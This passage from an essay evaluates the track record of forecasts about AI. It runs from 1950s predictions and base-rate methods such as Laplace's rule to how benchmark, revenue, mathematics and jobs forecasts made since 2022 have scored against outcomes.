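| Simon, 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong in 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | An explosion in machine intelligence around 1978 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Wrong in the 1990s |
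| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take 10 years | Wrong in 2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his predicted date back by 16 years, so the wait he predicted grew by eight years.

Simon's 1960 forecast is usually quoted without its context. He went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He was predicting what machines could do, and he expected most people to go on working. His forecast would not count as a prediction of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

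In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but the quotation is unreliable. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". McCarthy was more careful in 1977, giving a range of five to 500 years.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

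A handful of famous quotations is a poor sample, because people remember the ones that failed badly. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected them from the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

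Few of the 95 predictions came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using rules he lists in *AI timeline prediction data*. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent or partly intelligent machine, he used that date unchanged. He also included his own prediction from 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207, and classed himself as a non-expert.

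The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. But many forecasters chose similar time frames. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). Fifteen of the predictions, mostly from before the 1980s, had already failed, and their time frames looked much the same.

A popular explanation for why forecasters choose 20 years is that it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

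Research on expertise gives a more general reason to expect little from experts' predictions about AI. It suggests that people develop good judgement when they face similar cases repeatedly, can break a problem into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, while someone who predicted human-level AI in 1985 might wait a whole career for the result of that one prediction.

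The comparison doesn't show that experts and non-experts were equally accurate, only that they predicted similar waiting times. The collection's median predicted date is 2030, so as of December 2026 about half of its predictions have not yet come due.

AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, later cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, added some missing predictions, and ended up with 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 implied similar waits for AI, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied was only 0.13. The exception was a group of six predictions from before 1980, which all implied waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, all six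 would fall below it by luck 1.6% of the time.

The sample has a bias that cleaning the data can't remove. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The researchers had found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992. The joke that AI has always been 20 years away therefore fits the people who chose to talk about dates, but there were hardly any of them for two decades.

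A 1972 survey gives the views of less vocal researchers. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the answers of computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost every survey since. She counts 63 respondents, compared with 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about how the poll was run. The answer options were also coarse, so someone who expected 35 years might have ticked 50.

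Even these cautious scientists were mostly too early. Their median date was 2022, and few people would say machines had reached adult human intelligence by then. But they were much closer than Simon or Good. AI Impacts found the same difference in more recent data, where surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. People who expect AI soon have more reason to give interviews about it, so headlines will make any profession look more excited than it is.

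### Technology forecasts in general

Several researchers have scored the accuracy of technology forecasts in general, which cover hundreds of separate events, whereas human-level AI is only one. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned one of the larger reviews to learn how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Her team could check 435 of the forecasts, and 152 of those (35%) succeeded.

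| Forecasts | Checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years ahead | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years ahead | 260 | 36% |
| About technology | 128 | 37% |
| About the economy | 91 | 18% |
| From trends in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| From models | 109 | 38% |
| From scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| From expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Surprisingly, the success rate barely changes with how far ahead a forecast looks. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts of more than ten years did worse than shorter ones. Perhaps accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off, partly because the 30%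 rule gives a distant forecast more years in which to come true.

The large differences between methods depend on very few documents. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND report, so their 16% success rate may reflect that report as much as expert opinion in general. Half of the successes from numerical trends come from a single NASA report. Without it, the rate for trends drops from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models. Forecasts based on data still seem preferable to those based on a feeling, but these figures support that preference less strongly than they appear to.

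Mullins also found that events were about equally likely to come earlier or later than forecast, so a low success rate doesn't imply that AI will progress more slowly than predicted. For example, a forecast that AI will do most of an accountant's work in 2036 counts as a failure if AI does so in 2029.

In one review, forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts about technology as a whole. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to Open Philanthropy, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, asked eight experts to grade the predictions. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but in computers and communication about 80% had. Forecasts about military technology also did well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts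 of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found that forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 had an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1.

Whether a success rate of 35% or 80% is impressive depends on how hard the forecasts were, and readers can rarely tell that from the old reports. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes several problems. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and most come without a probability. A list can also score well by including easy forecasts, such as that the world's population will keep growing. Few of the original forecasters probably expected anyone to check their accuracy. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Open Philanthropy does not find her model of such a guess convincing.

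Her team found more than 40% of the usable forecasts impossible to verify, and nobody knows whether those did better or worse than the rest. I would treat "about a third" as a rough figure for long-range forecasts that gave a date and came from serious institutions, not as the chance that a particular claim about AI is true.

### Predictions that machines would never do something

People who say that a machine will never do something are forecasting too. The most famous of them is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that researchers were trying to write down rules for abilities that people don't exercise by following rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong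 and colleagues agree that Dreyfus, an outsider, predicted better than the scientists at Dartmouth, although almost any sensible test of reliability would have favoured the scientists.

Dreyfus often overstated his argument by writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. His claim has held up well for those methods, but not for digital computers in general. Today's language models run on digital computers, but they learn from examples instead of depending on rules written by hand.

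Claude Shannon, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, made a similar point in 1961 but didn't say "never". He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, fit that description fairly well.

Claims about particular tasks have been less accurate. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate properly because translation needs intuition, but people now use machine translation every day. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming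 traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program, and six years later Google announced its self-driving cars.

Some claims of impossibility can't fail in this way. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. As Armstrong and Sotala note, a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute him. But his argument gives lawyers no reason to think AI can't replace them, since a client can use a good contract whether or not the system that drafted it understood it.

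A claim that something will never happen can be proved false on any day but can't be proved true, so every such claim that has been settled has failed. Counting those failures therefore can't show that "never" is always wrong. A fairer measure would be the share of all such claims that failed within, say, 30 years, but there seems to be no study of that kind. The examples do suggest, as a rule of thumb, that objections to a specific method hold up better than objections to machines in general.

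### Laplace's rule and its faults

If nobody has succeeded at something so far, the simplest base rate is zero, which can't be right for an event that is possible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better answer. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start by regarding every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is

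1/(n + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the 2 as a pair of imaginary trials, one success and one failure, which stand for the knowledge that both are possible. To look k years ahead, multiply the chances of failing in each year. Almost everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of at least one success in the next k years, after n years without one, is k/(n + k + 1). From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 years without artificial general intelligence (AGI), leaving aside the view that it has already arrived. The rule therefore gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI in the next ten years.

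Laplace's rule looks unreasonable, even though this number looks plausible, because the rule would have given such high chances early on. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. In 1960, after four years without success, it would have given Simon's 20-year forecast a 20/25, or 80%, chance of being right.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the structure and replaces the starting point. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If the chance in the first year was 1/N instead of 1/2, the chance of success in the next k years becomes

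k/(N + n + k − 1)

To choose N, he looked at several reference classes. He considered the most informative to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. The table applies his starting points to the ten years from 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Basis | Chance in the next ten years |
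|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Laplace's rule | 12% |
| 1/50 | Optimistic reading of scientific fields' record | 7.8% |
| 1/170 | How often mathematicians settle notable conjectures | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | Davidson's central estimate | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | Low end of his preferred range | 0.9% |

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. A year of AI research in the 1970s, with few researchers and slow computers, was a much smaller attempt than a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total research effort so far as one trial. He assumed AI research grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research in general. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. With his central starting point, this raises the chance for the ten years from 2026 from 2.6% to about 5%.

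He also counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, were 4% by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power. Part of that last increase comes from a different choice, because he gave weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when computers became comparable to the brain. (Blending the methods, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%.)

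His cautious scenario assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster growth in spending raises the estimate by adding future trials, but it also lowers it because more trials have already failed.

Davidson's most useful result is that 70 years without success lower the estimated chance of AGI only slightly. A starting chance of 1/300 per year falls to 1/370. The past 70 years alone therefore can't justify a 1% chance of AGI in the next decade. Anyone who gives that estimate must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries, or know something else that makes it unlikely.

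The method deliberately ignores how capable AI is, so its results are only a starting point. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time fell far short of AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because AI has become more capable.

### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

Suppose someone has predicted every year since 1956 that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and it arrives in 2030. The 54 predictions up to 2009 are wrong and the next 20 are right, though the forecaster learned nothing in between. So a long run of failures doesn't show that the next forecast will fail, and an eventual success wouldn't show any insight. The 54 failures also all happened because human-level AI had not arrived yet, so they are closer to one observation than to 54.

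Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can date because it needs a new idea. They took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a proof in 2026 was about 0.6%, close to the usual rate for notable conjectures. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with the help of AI. The low estimate was still defensible, since events with a 0.6% chance do happen, but 166 years without a proof did not guarantee another year without one.

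Repeated failure is evidence about how people chose their dates. If forecasters had been picking up real signs of progress, their predicted wait for AI should have shortened as the years passed. In predictions made up to 2012, it stayed about the same, and experts predicted much the same wait as everyone else. Such dates are therefore weak evidence of when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far more uncertain about any date for AI. That means taking both earlier and later arrival more seriously, though many readers take it only as a reason to expect later arrival.

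The old record therefore counts most against forecasters who still rely on a general feeling that AI is a couple of decades off. Some recent forecasts don't fit that description. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI has shrunk since 2016 by far more than the time that has passed, and Elon Musk, in his forecast of August 2026, looked only 16 months ahead. Shorter waits could reflect real evidence or just excitement about chatbots. But forecasters can now find out within months whether they were right about the next step in AI, feedback that Simon and Minsky hardly had.

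## How forecasts of AI made since 2022 have scored

Since 2022, enough forecasts about AI have resolved to compare groups of forecasters. Most concern what AI systems can do, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, had already concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The forecasts that predicted changes too early came mainly from company leaders, especially about jobs.

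### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later started LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

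Four of the questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
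| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. Since the event happened, the Brier scores are:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

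Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. They look similar even though the experts thought the gold medal almost four times as likely as the other group did, because the Brier score does little to separate people who all considered an event very unlikely.

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate was wrong. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for all four results. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. These odds are too extreme, because the results aren't independent: a better language model does better on every test. But both groups clearly expected slower progress than there was.

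Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

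The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules beat the typical individual forecaster, but many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

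Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions did not help the institute identify whose long-term views to trust, which it had hoped to do. Participants who did well held much the same views on the risks of the coming century as those who did badly, and every correlation was close to zero. Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a person's views about the world in 2050 are right. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

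### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who expect AI to advance quickly did better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI reports how their median forecasts turned out:

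| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
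| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but many respondents answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. These earlier respondents were a year too slow, and the later ones only had to predict the rise from 24% to 41%.

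On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend because they thought the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins security competitions might also be useful to criminals. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' forecasts were too high, partly because they expected scores to rise quickly to the top of the scale, as benchmark scores often do.

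Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, but this result is much weaker than the one on benchmarks.

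The forecast of yearly revenue (the current monthly rate multiplied by twelve) was the largest miss. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even with the right figure, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

These forecasters were enthusiasts who chose to take part, and 2025 was a year of fast progress. Their forecasts would presumably have scored badly in a slow year. Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show that expecting HLMI early makes people better at forecasting the year ahead.

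Forecasters also seem too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini reports on asking readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. They could make the ranges as wide as they liked, even 0% to 100%. But when he asked how AI would rank in a major programming contest by 2027, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the result, whatever it is. He found the same overconfidence on all his questions, among people who expect AGI soon and among those who don't.

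### Questions that LEAP's panel underestimated

LEAP began in the summer of 2025, when the faster progress was already visible, yet its panelists were still too slow on several questions. Most of the dates haven't arrived, but AI has already passed or nearly reached the forecast level:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), 2026 | Median expert: 14% | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
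| Task length that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast came from a survey that ended on 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect AI to score 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score about five years early by solving five of the test's 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and had together solved three different ones, so AI as a whole went from three problems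 to five. That is real progress, but on a test this small, two problems change the score by 13 percentage points.

The forecast of task length (a system's "time horizon") became outdated even faster. The best result was 1.5 hours when the panel's spring 2026 survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, nearly matched what experts and superforecasters had expected by December. The superforecasters were slightly bolder than the experts on this question. They had been much more cautious in the 2022 tournament, so they may have learned from their misses.

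### Benjamin Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the main groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though just slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

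He scored himself as well. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as company hype. He counts about three of its rough numbers for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow. Later, as a LEAP panelist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were far too slow.

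Todd is frank about his own errors, but he chose the questions and is one of the forecasters he scored. His finding that nearly everyone expected progress to be too slow also supports his earlier public argument that AI would move fast. Many of his questions are about benchmarks and revenue, where numbers are easy to find, and more questions about offices and hospitals might have changed the ranking. His rule about company leaders is based on his impressions, not on a list of every promise they made.

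A less friendly count exists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had come due and only one had come true, the gold medal at the 2025 olympiad. Three of the four misses are recent claims by company leaders: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce during it. (The fourth is an older claim, by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would make radiologists obsolete.)

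The two records conflict less than they seem to. If a leader predicts something for December and it happens the following June, the forecast is a miss in the ledger but roughly right in Todd's record. The ledger also consists of loud predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Its count is worth taking seriously when the question is whether something will happen by a given date, although it rests on only five cases. Todd's record is more informative about whether something will happen within a few years.

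His rule is not a safe guide to forecasts that differ much from the promises behind it. Applied to the forecast Musk made in August 2026, which looked 16 months ahead, it would give a range from the end of 2027 to August 2030. But Musk's forecast covered everything digital, while those promises were mostly narrower and had shorter deadlines.

People close to the AI companies have also underestimated progress at times. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that 1.3 remains possible.

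### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story included dozens of numbers that could be checked against real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the story's authors, compared how fast each quantity had moved in reality and in the story. It estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, so a change that takes 12 months in the story would take about 18 in reality.

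The average covers large differences between predictions. The story predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its revenue at the end of 2025 was slightly higher than predicted. For September 2026, the story predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $38 billion a year, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

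The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction. The 66% figure uses the curve in the story's published graph, which was drawn with an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions together when averaging, which gave about 65%. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75%, and people who grade their own forecasts usually favor the method that makes them look better.

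In August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace, so a year in the story takes 13 to 17 months in reality. This agrees with Todd's rule for company leaders. But in their November update, as quoted by thezvi, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI's contribution to AI research is about five months ahead of the story if METR's figures for Anthropic are right.

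Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has moved his dates both later and earlier. His median forecast for the full automation of programming was 2029 in February 2026 and November 2027 in August. In November, according to Mother Jones, he wrote that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all. AI 2027 has been surprisingly accurate about 2025 and most of 2026, but its most dramatic claims are about 2027, and nobody can grade those yet.

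The investor Nathan Benaich ends his yearly survey of AI, most recently *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following year's edition. The page that collects the grades (State of AI Report, 2026) lists 69 forecasts made since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Forecasts from the 2022 to 2025 editions account for 17 of the hits, 10 of the partial hits and 12 of the misses. With half credit for partial hits, their success rate is 56%, about the same as for the whole record.

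Many of these predictions were for unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so 56% is a better score than it would be on questions with two equally likely answers. Benaich's team grades its own predictions. It gives no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. Scores by topic are more informative. In the editions up to 2024, forecasts about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, forecasts about research 63%, and forecasts about investment and geopolitics 38% each, though these last two groups had only four forecasts each.

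Many of the missed forecasts came true later than predicted. In 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. The prediction counted as a miss in 2024 but later came true. A 2018 forecast that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade conflict between the United States and China also came true late.

### Mathematics, the largest miss

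In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Todd writes that AI also seems to have solved another of them in September.

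The respondents to the AI Impacts survey work on AI themselves, so ignorance of the technology can't explain the miss. Part of it may come from the way people answer such surveys. The respondents' pooled answers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better than people, at 2042, but gave a date 12 years later for one famous mathematical problem. The problem should not have the later date, because "every task" includes mathematics. Respondents probably associated the mathematical problem with genius and "every task" with ordinary work.

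LEAP's panel scored better, but still poorly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median for 2027 was 10%, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Todd's forecast for the end of 2027 was 7%, which gives a score of 0.86. He had expected AI to get good at hard problems with known answers but to struggle with problems that needed a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted that AI would succeed. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it pure fantasy.

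### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives several reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to many others. The main one is that he didn't trust the recent trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to its older, slower rate. He often chose a number about halfway between the two, which leads to large errors when growth is exponential. Suppose some measure of AI used to double every eight months and now doubles every four, and a cautious forecaster assumes six. After two years, the measure would have grown 64-fold, compared with 8-fold under the old trend. The forecaster would have predicted 16-fold, a quarter of the true figure.

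Another reason is that benchmark scores mislead people who read them as ordinary percentages. On a new and difficult test, going from 2% to 4% looks like almost nothing, but it means that AI solves twice as many problems as before. If the same improvement happens again at 10%, the score goes to about 20%, not to 12%. A more exact way to see this uses odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. If the odds double at regular intervals, the score develops like this:

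| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |

If an AI starts at 2% on a test and its odds of answering a question correctly keep doubling, the first three doublings raise its score by 12 points, to 14%. Someone who extends that trend in a straight line would expect 26% after three more doublings, but the score would be 57%. Near the top, each doubling adds fewer points than the last. No real test follows this pattern exactly, but it reasonably describes how FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in under two years. It may also help explain why people's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, since the score was already 72% when many of them answered.

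Benchmark saturation adds to the problem. Once AI scores 95%, a benchmark can no longer show further progress, so researchers write a harder one on which AI starts near zero. Forecasters therefore usually make predictions about a benchmark when scores are low and progress looks slowest. When the starting score is 2%, a forecast also has far more room to be too low than too high. This choice of questions must explain some of the one-sidedness of the record.

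Simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament for a related reason. Extending a trend requires no opinion about whether AI can "really" do mathematics, and such opinions seem to have misled people. But trend lines miss changes in the speed of progress. Todd says he also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

The many misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them happened when language models improved faster than people expected between 2022 and 2026. They are closer to one surprise than to dozens, as with the old failed dates for human-level AI. If progress slowed in 2027, the same forecasters with the same habits might all turn out to have predicted too much progress. Forecasters can also correct themselves. Todd believes he had fixed his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

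### Forecasts about jobs ran early

At a conference in Australia in May 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Thubron, *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). In June 2025 he had warned that whole categories of jobs could disappear. At the conference he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was glad to be wrong.

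Dario Amodei had also changed his emphasis. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes his new argument that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. Both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a promise of higher productivity is more appealing than a warning of mass unemployment. Even so, Altman's admission fits the employment figures up to that point. Amodei's original forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed yet.

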